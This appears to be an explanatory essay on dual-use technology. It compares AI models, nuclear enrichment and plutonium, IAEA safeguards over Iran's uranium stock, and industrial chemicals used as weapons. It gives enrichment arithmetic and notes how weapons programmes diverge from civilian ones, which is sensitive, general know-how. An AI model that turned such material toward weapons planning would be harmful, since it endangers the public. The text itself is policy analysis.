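# Levels of dual use: shared knowledge, materials, facilities and end products

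## The four levels at which civilian and military technology overlap

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Almost every technology fits that description to some degree, so the label is not very informative unless we also know how much the two applications have in common. A nuclear power reactor and a nuclear bomb use the same physics, but they are different objects, and a bomb needs higher-grade uranium or plutonium than a typical power reactor uses as fuel.

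An artificial intelligence (AI) model, by contrast, can be the same object in both settings. Hospitals in China run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes them for anyone to download. Chinese army hospitals reportedly also use them to suggest treatment plans to doctors, according to The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military*. In July 2026 a Chinese military purchasing notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems, and asked for support for "intelligent attack", according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The article added that the US congressional committees behind the finding had identified no live operation in which the military used the model, so the notice is evidence only of what the army wanted to buy. Still, the same downloaded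 file could be used in a hospital and on a cyber range without alteration.

### Civilian and military, good and harmful

Trade law defines dual use by the kind of user. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's regulation covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military purposes. People who work on biology usually use the term for research that could be misused. The World Health Organization defines dual-use research of concern as research that promises a clear benefit but that someone could easily misapply to do harm, a definition that Riebe, Schmid and Reuter list alongside several others in *Creative Uses of IT*. *Limits of Dual Use*, a set of letters published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2018, traces this moral sense of the term to 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a mousepox virus with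 100% lethality.

The two senses of dual use, civilian versus military and beneficial versus harmful, overlap less than one might expect. Treating a soldier's post-traumatic stress with a drug is a military use and a beneficial one, as is giving treatment advice in an army hospital. A highly lethal virus makes a poor weapon for an army because nobody can control it after release, but that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. Evans and Commins (2017), in *When scientific advances can both help and hurt humanity*, add a further distinction between offence and defence. Their example is Project Clear Vision (1997–2000), in which American researchers recreated Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents. The US government called the work defensive, but it came close to violating the treaty banning biological weapons.

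The civilian-military sense of "dual use" is the more useful starting point for comparing technologies, since most arms treaties and trade controls are based on it. Where the likely misuser is a terrorist or a criminal, the term refers to civilian and harmful uses instead.

### Knowledge, materials, facilities and end products

Civilian and military users can share a technology at four levels.

| Level | What the two uses share | Example |
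|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Science, designs and practical know-how | Nuclear physics serves the designers of reactors and of bombs |
| Materials | Substances that go into both products | Thiodiglycol is a common solvent and an ingredient of mustard gas |
| Facilities | Plants and production equipment | A plant that enriches uranium, raising its grade, can supply power stations or a bomb programme |
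| End products | The finished thing that people put to use | One AI model can advise a doctor or help an attacker break into a network |

The four levels are a way of sorting cases, and no treaty or statute uses quite the same divisions. They also don't form a strict hierarchy. If the end product is the same, everything that went into making it was the same too, but earlier levels can overlap only in part. For example, one pest-control spraying technique shares know-how with biological weapons but not material. It turns a bacterium that kills gypsy moths into an aerosol of particles a few microns across, and it would do the same for anthrax because the two bacteria are very similar.

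That example comes from the philosopher John Forge, who distinguishes research, technologies and artefacts in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2010). He uses "research" to mean all the work that goes into finding out how to do something. A technology is the resulting body of instructions, such as plans, blueprints and engineering drawings. An artefact is any material outcome, including a natural organism that somebody has prepared for a purpose. Forge's research and technologies both fall under knowledge in the four-level scheme, while his artefacts include materials, facilities and end products.

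Forge's version makes finer distinctions about knowledge, which helps a biologist deciding whether to run an experiment. But it is too coarse for comparing a drum of solvent, a factory and a finished rocket. It classes all three as artefacts, though they differ greatly in the work needed to turn them to military use and in how that change can be detected.

Forge also proposes defining an item as dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone could use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone could use it in an improvised weapon, provided that weapons were not its primary purpose. The word "sufficiently" keeps the category manageable, because almost anything, including scissors, could be misused as a weapon. For Forge, whether an item qualifies therefore depends on time and place. Scissors are dual use at the airport security gate but not at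 the baggage claim. Some countries regulate ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because it can be used to make bombs.

Riebe and colleagues object that Forge's definition leaves out technologies that could do serious harm without being part of a weapon, such as research that leads to a laboratory accident. The definition also fits poorly with technologies that began as military and later became civilian, such as nuclear energy, because it treats weapons as the secondary use. The four levels don't assume that either use came first.

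These definitions reflect a practical disagreement about when to control a technology. Forge concludes that control works best early, at the stage of knowledge, because a group that never acquires the technique can't carry out the threat. Riebe and colleagues point out that potential for harm is hardest to judge in basic research and becomes clearer as a technology matures. Early control would therefore be the most thorough, but it would have to rely on the weakest evidence of potential harm.

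### How an AI model is made and run

The scheme is harder to apply to AI than to older technologies, and the reasons depend on how developers build a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages.

A developer needs data, algorithms and chips. For the data, workers collect, clean and filter a huge number of examples from across the internet. The algorithms are the procedures a computer uses to learn from those examples. The chips supply compute, the processing power for the calculations.

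The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, when the model gets an example wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. What it has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

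Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which needs less compute and more human labour, developers train the model further on selected material, such as a large collection of radiological images, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. They then build a system around the model, with a chat window, access to the web and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests. The model's safeguards consist of safety training, filters and rules on who can use it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

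Running a trained model, known as inference, also takes chips, though answering a single request takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Models that work through intermediate steps before answering need more. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests, which allows it to watch for misuse and cut people off. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights instead. They cannot recall these open-weight models, and users can more easily remove the safeguards. Even when the weights are private, other developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have passed on considerable ability with as few as 1,000 examples.

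Algorithms belong to the level of knowledge, data centres to facilities and trained models to end products. Chips are harder to place because they are pieces of equipment that developers accumulate in bulk, as they would a material.

The civilian and military paths can separate at almost any stage after pre-training. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that a custom version of its chatbot would join the Pentagon's AI platform. According to Breaking Defense (2026), that version runs in an authorised government cloud with its own safety controls, and its data stay apart from OpenAI's public models. At least part of the difference between the civilian and military products therefore lies in the system around the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. With an open-weight model, the paths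 may not separate until the model is used, when the only difference is what the user types.

### What to ask of each case

Five questions make the cases comparable:

- What do the civilian and military uses share?
- Where is the point of divergence, the step in development or production after which the two paths differ?
- How much time and work does conversion take, that is, turning a civilian material, plant or product to military use?
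- Can an outsider see it happening?
- Can anyone deny others access?

If the civilian and military paths diverge late, a government can do most of the work toward a weapon through legitimate civilian activity, and the remaining conversion may be short. A short conversion is a problem mainly when other governments can't see it, because they then have no time to react.

In arms control research, distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends partly on physical appearance. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a freighter lacks, whereas a microbe looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and in a weapons programme. It also depends on production, since different methods leave different traces. Deployment can also reveal a military purpose, and slow conversion to military use gives observers more time to notice. These signs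 can conflict, so judging overall distinguishability as high or low requires deciding which of them matters most in each case.

The same research pairs distinguishability with integration, which is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Integration matters because it affects how much inspectors might learn. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little beyond the nuclear programme. In a drone factory, the same inspector could pick up secrets about many other weapons and commercial products, so a government has more reason to refuse inspections. Integration can differ sharply between the military and civilian sides. Armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides setting off avalanches safely. Chemical weapons, by contrast, belong to a few specialised units, while the chemical industry supplies nearly every part of the economy.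 The case of rockets and satellites covers how well the two measures explain the record of arms control.

The last of the five questions concerns excludability, an economics term for how far the holder of an input or product can keep others from using it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts chips with data and algorithms on this point. Whoever holds a chip can shut others out, most simply by unplugging it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user occupies. Data and algorithms can be kept secret, but once they are published, their owner has little control over who uses them. Forge similarly observes that a regulator who misses one shipment of a dangerous artefact can still stop the next, but cannot take back knowledge of how to make a weapon once it has spread.

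How easily a technology can be governed depends partly on how widely it has spread. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, compared three fields. Fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and fewer than ten supplied nuclear technology of that kind. In biology, a group of exporting countries controlled more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, many of them in use in ordinary laboratories around the world. Harris found that cyber weapons required no special materials or facilities, only computers, which are everywhere. She concluded that nuclear technology was the easiest of the three to govern and information technology the hardest. That ranking predates AI models whose training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Some analysts compare these chips with uranium because they give at least one branch of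 information technology a scarce physical input.

### Export control

The usual legal means of denying access across borders is export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. The European Union's list ranges from nuclear materials through electronics and computers to aerospace and propulsion. An exporter applies to a national authority and states who will receive the item, in which country and for what purpose. An individual licence covers one end user for up to two years. For some destinations, including Japan and the United States, a general authorisation permits certain exports under set conditions. Unlisted items also need a licence if they are for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

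These laws cover more than shipments of physical goods. Under the EU rules, according to EUR-Lex, a researcher who transmits a controlled item electronically or carries it abroad in person counts as an exporter. DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, warns its staff that "technology" in this area of law means knowledge, in the form of documents, know-how and assistance. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the case of a Norwegian professor who welcomed four Iranian doctoral candidates to his laboratory. A district court sentenced him to eight months in prison because they had access to a scanning electron microscope there, although it never left the laboratory. Such microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s and are standard equipment in materials research, but they can also be used to study the aluminium alloys in centrifuges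 that enrich uranium.

Both the EU regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement through which 42 countries coordinate their control lists, exempt software that is generally available to the public. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that this leaves the status of general-purpose AI unclear. A licence requirement works only while the supplier can still withhold the item, and a developer can no longer do that once it posts a model's weights for download.

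## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs both release energy by fission. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction at a steady rate, whereas in a bomb it has to multiply within about a millionth of a second, before the explosion scatters the material.

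That difference in speed determines which materials each can use. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors slow neutrons with water or graphite and need fuel that is only 3 to 5% uranium-235. A bomb leaves no time for neutrons to slow down, so it needs fissile material, which can sustain a fast chain reaction. This is either uranium that is typically about 90% uranium-235 or plutonium, a metal that forms inside reactors.

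### The problem as it looked in 1946

American officials saw the overlap years before anyone had built a nuclear power station. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked a board of consultants how the world could keep atomic energy peaceful. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and its leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, started from the observation that much of the work on atomic power is interchangeable with work on bombs.

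The consultants did not think that promises and inspections would be enough. If each country ran its own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to detect a change of intention inside plants that were legal. A total ban on atomic energy was no better, because enforcing it would take more policing than people could sustain and would still leave nobody secure.

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed separating dangerous nuclear activities from safe ones. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and all fissile material, run the plants that produced it, and release small amounts to countries for peaceful work. No government would then have a legitimate reason to operate such a plant, so seizing one from the Authority would give the rest of the world a clear warning.

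The board called its scheme only "a place to begin". The United States took an altered version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. The treaty is fairly close to the arrangement the consultants had considered inadequate. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to plants of their own.

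### Enriching uranium

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons both begin with uranium ore. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate, and a conversion plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. These steps are the same whether the uranium is meant for a reactor or a weapon.

The next step is enrichment. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically, so plants separate them using the slight difference in their weight. In a gas centrifuge, a rotor spins the hexafluoride at very high speed. Molecules containing uranium-238 are just under 1% heavier and drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them into cascades, where each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

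Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The calculation needs the masses and grades of three streams: the feed that goes in, the product that comes out, and the tails, the depleted uranium left over. All the uranium, and all the uranium-235, must end up in either the product or the tails. For one kilogram of product, this gives

feed = (product grade − tails grade) / (feed grade − tails grade)

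and the tails are whatever remains of the feed. A value function then assigns a number to each grade *x*, written as a fraction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails minus the value of the feed, with each value multiplied by the mass of that material.

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 4% uranium-235, a normal grade for power reactors, takes 9.002 kg of natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 8.002 kg of tails at 0.3%. The separative work is 2.924 + (8.002 × 5.771) − (9.002 × 4.869), or about 5.3 units. With the same feed and tails grades, one kilogram at 90% takes 218 kg of natural uranium and about 193 units of work.

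Weapons-grade uranium therefore takes about 36 times as much work per kilogram as reactor fuel, but most of that work comes early in the process. The table shows the stages of enriching 218 kg of natural uranium to produce one kilogram at 90%.

| Grade reached | Uranium remaining (kg) | Work done so far (units) | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 24 | 128 | 66% |
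| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 193 | 100% |

By the time the uranium reaches 4% uranium-235, two-thirds of the enrichment work is done and almost nine-tenths of the original mass has been removed as tails, so the centrifuges have far less gas left to process.

An estimate of Iran's capacity supports this. In November 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a research group in Washington, calculated that Iran would need about five and a half months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, but only about a month and a half from uranium enriched to just under 5%. Starting with the enriched uranium would save 73% of the time, close to the 71% that the formula gives for feed at 5%.

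The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons because the separation depends on the weights of the molecules and the speed and dimensions of the rotor, which do not change with the enrichment level of the gas. Reaching the 90% enrichment used in weapons takes more stages, which operators can add by rearranging the pipes between machines or passing the product through the plant again.

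An enrichment plant just big enough to supply one large power reactor could instead make material for around twenty bombs a year. The reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and producing that much at 4% enrichment takes about 106,000 units of work. Making enough 90% uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units, based on the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg of uranium-235. If the plant started with 4% fuel, each bomb would need only about 1,800 more units and some 670 kg of that fuel, roughly a thirtieth of what the reactor uses in a year.

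Turning weapons material into fuel is much easier than the reverse, since it only requires mixing. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold the resulting fuel to the United States, which used it to generate about a tenth of its electricity.

### Plutonium from reactor fuel

When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays, usually within a few days. Every reactor that runs on uranium therefore makes plutonium, whether or not its owner wants any, and a large one leaves more than 200 kg a year in its spent fuel.

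Plutonium is hard to extract from spent fuel because the fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it by remote control behind thick shielding. In reprocessing, they dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. France does this on a large scale for civilian purposes and puts the plutonium back into power reactors as mixed fuel. Most countries with nuclear power don't reprocess their fuel.

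Some medical work uses the same equipment as plutonium separation, including hot cells, which are shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive material with mechanical arms. Iran has hot cells at its Tehran research reactor and at a neighbouring plant for separating medical isotopes. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, inspectors need to monitor both sites before they can say whether any reprocessing is going on. In the 1990s, Iran experimentally separated small amounts of plutonium at a third laboratory in Tehran.

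A single reactor can serve both purposes at once. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, supplied electricity to the public grid while making plutonium for the country's bombs. But the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, which makes the plutonium harder to use in a weapon. A weapons programme therefore removes fuel after weeks or months, while a power company leaves it in for several years to get more energy from it.

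Military use is easier to observe at some reactors than at others. Operators of light water reactors, the most common type, have to shut them down to change the fuel, and an unexpected shutdown is easy to notice. Many heavy water reactors can be refueled while running, and they use natural uranium, so their owners don't need an enrichment plant. *Dual-use Distinguishability* (2019) links the spread of light water reactors to a lower risk of conflict, because they gave countries a way to show that they wanted only energy. It links heavy water reactors and centrifuge plants to a higher risk, and some governments considered or used military force against these facilities.

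### Where the two paths separate

| Step | Power programme | Weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and conversion to gas | Ordinary ore and conversion plants | The same ore and plants |
| Enrichment | Centrifuges, to about 3–5% | The same centrifuges, to about 90% |
| Use in a reactor | Fuel stays in for years | Fuel comes out after weeks or months |
| Reprocessing | Optional, and few countries do it | Necessary for any plutonium bomb |
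| Manufacture | Ceramic pellets in metal tubes | Metal components, explosives and firing electronics |

On the uranium route, a weapons programme diverges from a civilian one when operators enrich past the grade that reactors need. On the plutonium route, it diverges when they decide to discharge fuel early or, if civilian reprocessing already exists, to divert plutonium that has already been separated. The last row is the only one where a weapons programme needs skills that a power company has no use for: shaping fissile metal and designing the explosives that bring it together fast enough. A programme can still fail at this stage, but much of the work needs no large plant, so this stage is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

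The two programmes also draw on the same people. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan, which based its weapons programme on them.

Sharing at the level of facilities is less common than the table might suggest. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, but Harris counted only 15 with plants for enrichment or reprocessing. The others buy their fuel, so they can have a large nuclear industry and trained staff without owning either type of plant that makes bomb material. Suppliers have therefore guarded those plants much more closely than reactors.

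### Safeguards as accounting

Under IAEA safeguards, each country declares its nuclear material and reports every change. Inspectors check these accounts by counting fuel assemblies, weighing cylinders and taking samples. For each plant and period, they add receipts to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock. The result would be zero if the measurements were perfect and the records truthful. Any other result is called "material unaccounted for".

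Countries also have to give the agency design information about their plants, so that inspectors know where material could be diverted. Between visits, cameras and seals maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. If that record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

The intensity of inspections depends on the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. IAEA (2026) defines highly enriched uranium as 20% uranium-235 or more. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as IAEA (2025) reminded Iran. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further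 enrichment in a centrifuge plant, the target is a year.

These figures have hardly changed since the 1970s because they depend on properties of the nucleus. Every explosive chain reaction needs a critical mass, which is enough material in one place that neutrons cause further fissions faster than they escape. That mass depends on how often a neutron splits a nucleus, how many new neutrons emerge and how densely the atoms are packed. Better engineering can reduce the amount needed but cannot change the nuclear properties. By contrast, the compute needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls as algorithms improve.

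The exact numbers are disputed. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued in the 1990s that experienced designers could build a weapon with much less material and that the IAEA should lower its thresholds. They disputed the size of the margin, but nobody in the debate expects the requirement to fall a thousandfold.

Accounting also becomes less reliable as plants grow. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that flow would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At plants like this, inspectors rely on cameras and continuous monitoring as well as accounting.

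Inspectors can also miss material that a country never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme in addition to its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and locations.

### Submarines, research reactors and contested plutonium

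Highly enriched uranium has uses other than bombs. The United States and Britain fuel their submarines with uranium enriched to more than 90%, which lets a compact reactor run for decades without new fuel. France uses low-enriched uranium and refuels its submarines more often. The NPT forbids nuclear weapons but not nuclear propulsion, and the standard safeguards agreement allows a country to remove submarine fuel from routine inspection. No country without nuclear weapons has yet done so. Australia, which plans to acquire submarines from the United States and Britain, and Brazil, which is developing its own, could be the first. A government could in principle use a submarine programme as cover for making weapons-grade uranium, and could legally keep some of it out of routine inspection.

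Research reactors are civilian, but many older ones used weapons-grade fuel. Since 1978 the United States has helped their operators switch to lower grades. According to the IAEA, the Tehran research reactor runs on fuel enriched to 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. In 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to 20% to fuel this reactor. The explanation was plausible, but enriching to 20% is nine-tenths of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium.

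People have also argued since 1946 about whether plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be used in a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants hoped that "denaturing" fissile material, by mixing in an isotope that spoils it for weapons, would make some of it safe to distribute. Their report became public on 28 March, and by 9 April the State Department had announced in its notice on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) that General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, had convened the project's scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered.

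Adding uranium-238 is a sound way to make uranium unsuitable for weapons, because removing it takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium is harder to make unusable. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, which can set off the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, and it also makes the metal hotter. But fast neutrons split plutonium-240 too, so its presence does not stop a bomb from working. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7% plutonium-240, compared with about 25% in plutonium from normal power reactor fuel.

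Parts of the nuclear industry regard this as a serious barrier. They note that no country has built its arsenal from such material, and that a government determined to build a bomb has better options. However, the United States disclosed in 1977 that it had successfully exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The test is weaker evidence than it appears because the government has never published the plutonium's exact composition, and in 1962 the label also covered plutonium of better quality than modern power reactors produce. Even so, a bomb that went off too early could explode with the force of several hundred tonnes of TNT. The IAEA applies the 8 kg figure to nearly all plutonium regardless of grade, which is sensible given how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

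### Peaceful nuclear explosions

For a time, governments claimed that the end product itself was dual use. The American Plowshare programme (1957–1977) tested nuclear explosives for digging harbours and canals and for releasing natural gas from rock. In the Sedan test of 1962, one buried device displaced about 12 million tons of earth. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 such explosions between 1965 and 1988, several to put out burning gas wells.

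Article V of the NPT promises countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions through an international body, while the supplying countries keep control of the devices. Articles I and II, however, treat weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices" alike, because the negotiators saw no technical way to let a country own a peaceful device that it couldn't also use as a weapon.

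On 18 May 1974, India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert. It had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India maintained that an explosion for engineering research was a peaceful purpose. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the project, acknowledged in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls.

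Peaceful nuclear explosions never became a business, because radioactive contamination made them unpopular and conventional methods were usually cheaper. They also showed that inspectors can do little when the civilian and military devices are the same. In a 1976 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited individual peaceful explosions to 150 kilotons, the limit they had already agreed for weapons tests, because otherwise either side could have tested a larger bomb by calling it a peaceful explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose.

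### Iran's uranium after the 2025 strikes

Iran had come closer to weapons-grade uranium than any other country without nuclear weapons in the NPT. On 13 June 2025, by the estimate of the IAEA, it held 9,040.5 kg of enriched uranium as hexafluoride:

- 2,391.1 kg enriched up to 2%
- 6,024.4 kg up to 5%
- 184.1 kg up to 20%
- 440.9 kg up to 60%

Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty that has ever produced uranium enriched to 60%. Its power station at Bushehr does not need such highly enriched uranium. The reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

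The 60% stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with a warning from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. Enriching enough of the stock to 90% for a single bomb would require about 126 separative work units, compared with 5,400 starting from natural uranium. A small plant could do this work and would be easier to hide than a large one.

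On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials have said that the strikes stopped enrichment, but the Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived.

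The attacks also ended the accounting. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, according to IAEA (2025), but never to the bombed ones. A September 2025 agreement in Cairo set out procedures for restoring inspections, but Iran declared it void in November. Verification stopped again when American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in June and September.

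Satellites can replace only some of what was lost. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Such images do not show whether a vehicle is carrying uranium. The stock is in gas cylinders, so it can be moved, unlike an enrichment plant or a reactor.

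The agency's knowledge of Iran's plants is also incomplete. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the 13th, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since February 2021 the agency has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it cannot say how many Iran has.

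The board put off the next formal step for over a year, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). Twenty-three of the 35 members voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that sanctions were unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them.

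*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments told the agency's board that, by 19 November, the agency had been without continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched stock for a year and a half. It should have been checking that material every month. The four governments accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. According to the Associated Press, Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also wanted assurances that information given to the agency would stay confidential. That concern is not unreasonable for a country whose declared facilities have been targets, but the uranium remains unaccounted for.

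The two sides also disagree about how far Iran may enrich. In December 2026, its mission in Vienna argued that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets a 3% ceiling, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). This is correct at least about the NPT, which bans making a bomb but does not mention a grade of uranium. Separate Security Council resolutions do require Iran to suspend all enrichment. The Council reinstated them in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), though Iran contests their legitimacy. A country under no such resolution can enrich to 60%, which is 98% of the work towards weapons-grade uranium, and still comply with the treaty as long as its purpose is peaceful and inspectors can account for the material.

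## Industrial chemicals and chemical weapons

Some industrial chemicals can serve civilian and military users in the same form, whereas reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium differ in enrichment. The civilian and military uses of phosgene have more in common than those of thiodiglycol, and those of chlorine have the most in common of the three.

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent in inks. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning that it reacts with other chemicals to form the gas. An ink maker and a weapons programme can buy the same product, and their use of it differs only when the weapons programme carries out that reaction. The military purpose is then hard to deny, because mustard gas has almost no civilian use. In the 1980s Iraq made mustard gas from imported thiodiglycol. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted one of its suppliers, the trader Frans van Anraat, of complicity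 in war crimes. He argued that he had not known how Iraq would use the chemical.

Chemical companies use phosgene to make plastics such as polyurethane, and the same gas caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. It needs no further reaction before it goes into shells, so a weapons programme only has to add the munition.

Chlorine may not need a purpose-built munition to be used as a weapon. Water companies disinfect drinking water with it, and suppliers deliver it in pressurised cylinders. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. About a century later, Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on towns.

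In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate military and civilian chemical technology as hard to tell apart. The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids, so an observer needs a sample to distinguish them. Much of the equipment in a chemical plant is multi-purpose, and many civilian plants could switch quickly to making warfare agents. Special units or delivery systems can reveal that an army is preparing a chemical attack, but until those appear, the army can pass off phosgene or chlorine as industrial stock.

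### A ban that depends on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production or storage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans producing and possessing them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Convention's inspections.

The negotiators could not ban chlorine or phosgene outright, so they used a general purpose criterion, which bans a substance depending on why someone holds it and how much they hold. Under the definition published by the OPCW, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on toxicity,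 and law enforcement.

Inspectors can check whether the quantity of a chemical fits a legitimate use, even though they cannot observe intent. For example, a few tonnes of thiodiglycol are normal in a large ink factory but suspicious in a small one. The criterion also covers substances the negotiators never considered, because it bans anything toxic unless it has a legitimate purpose.

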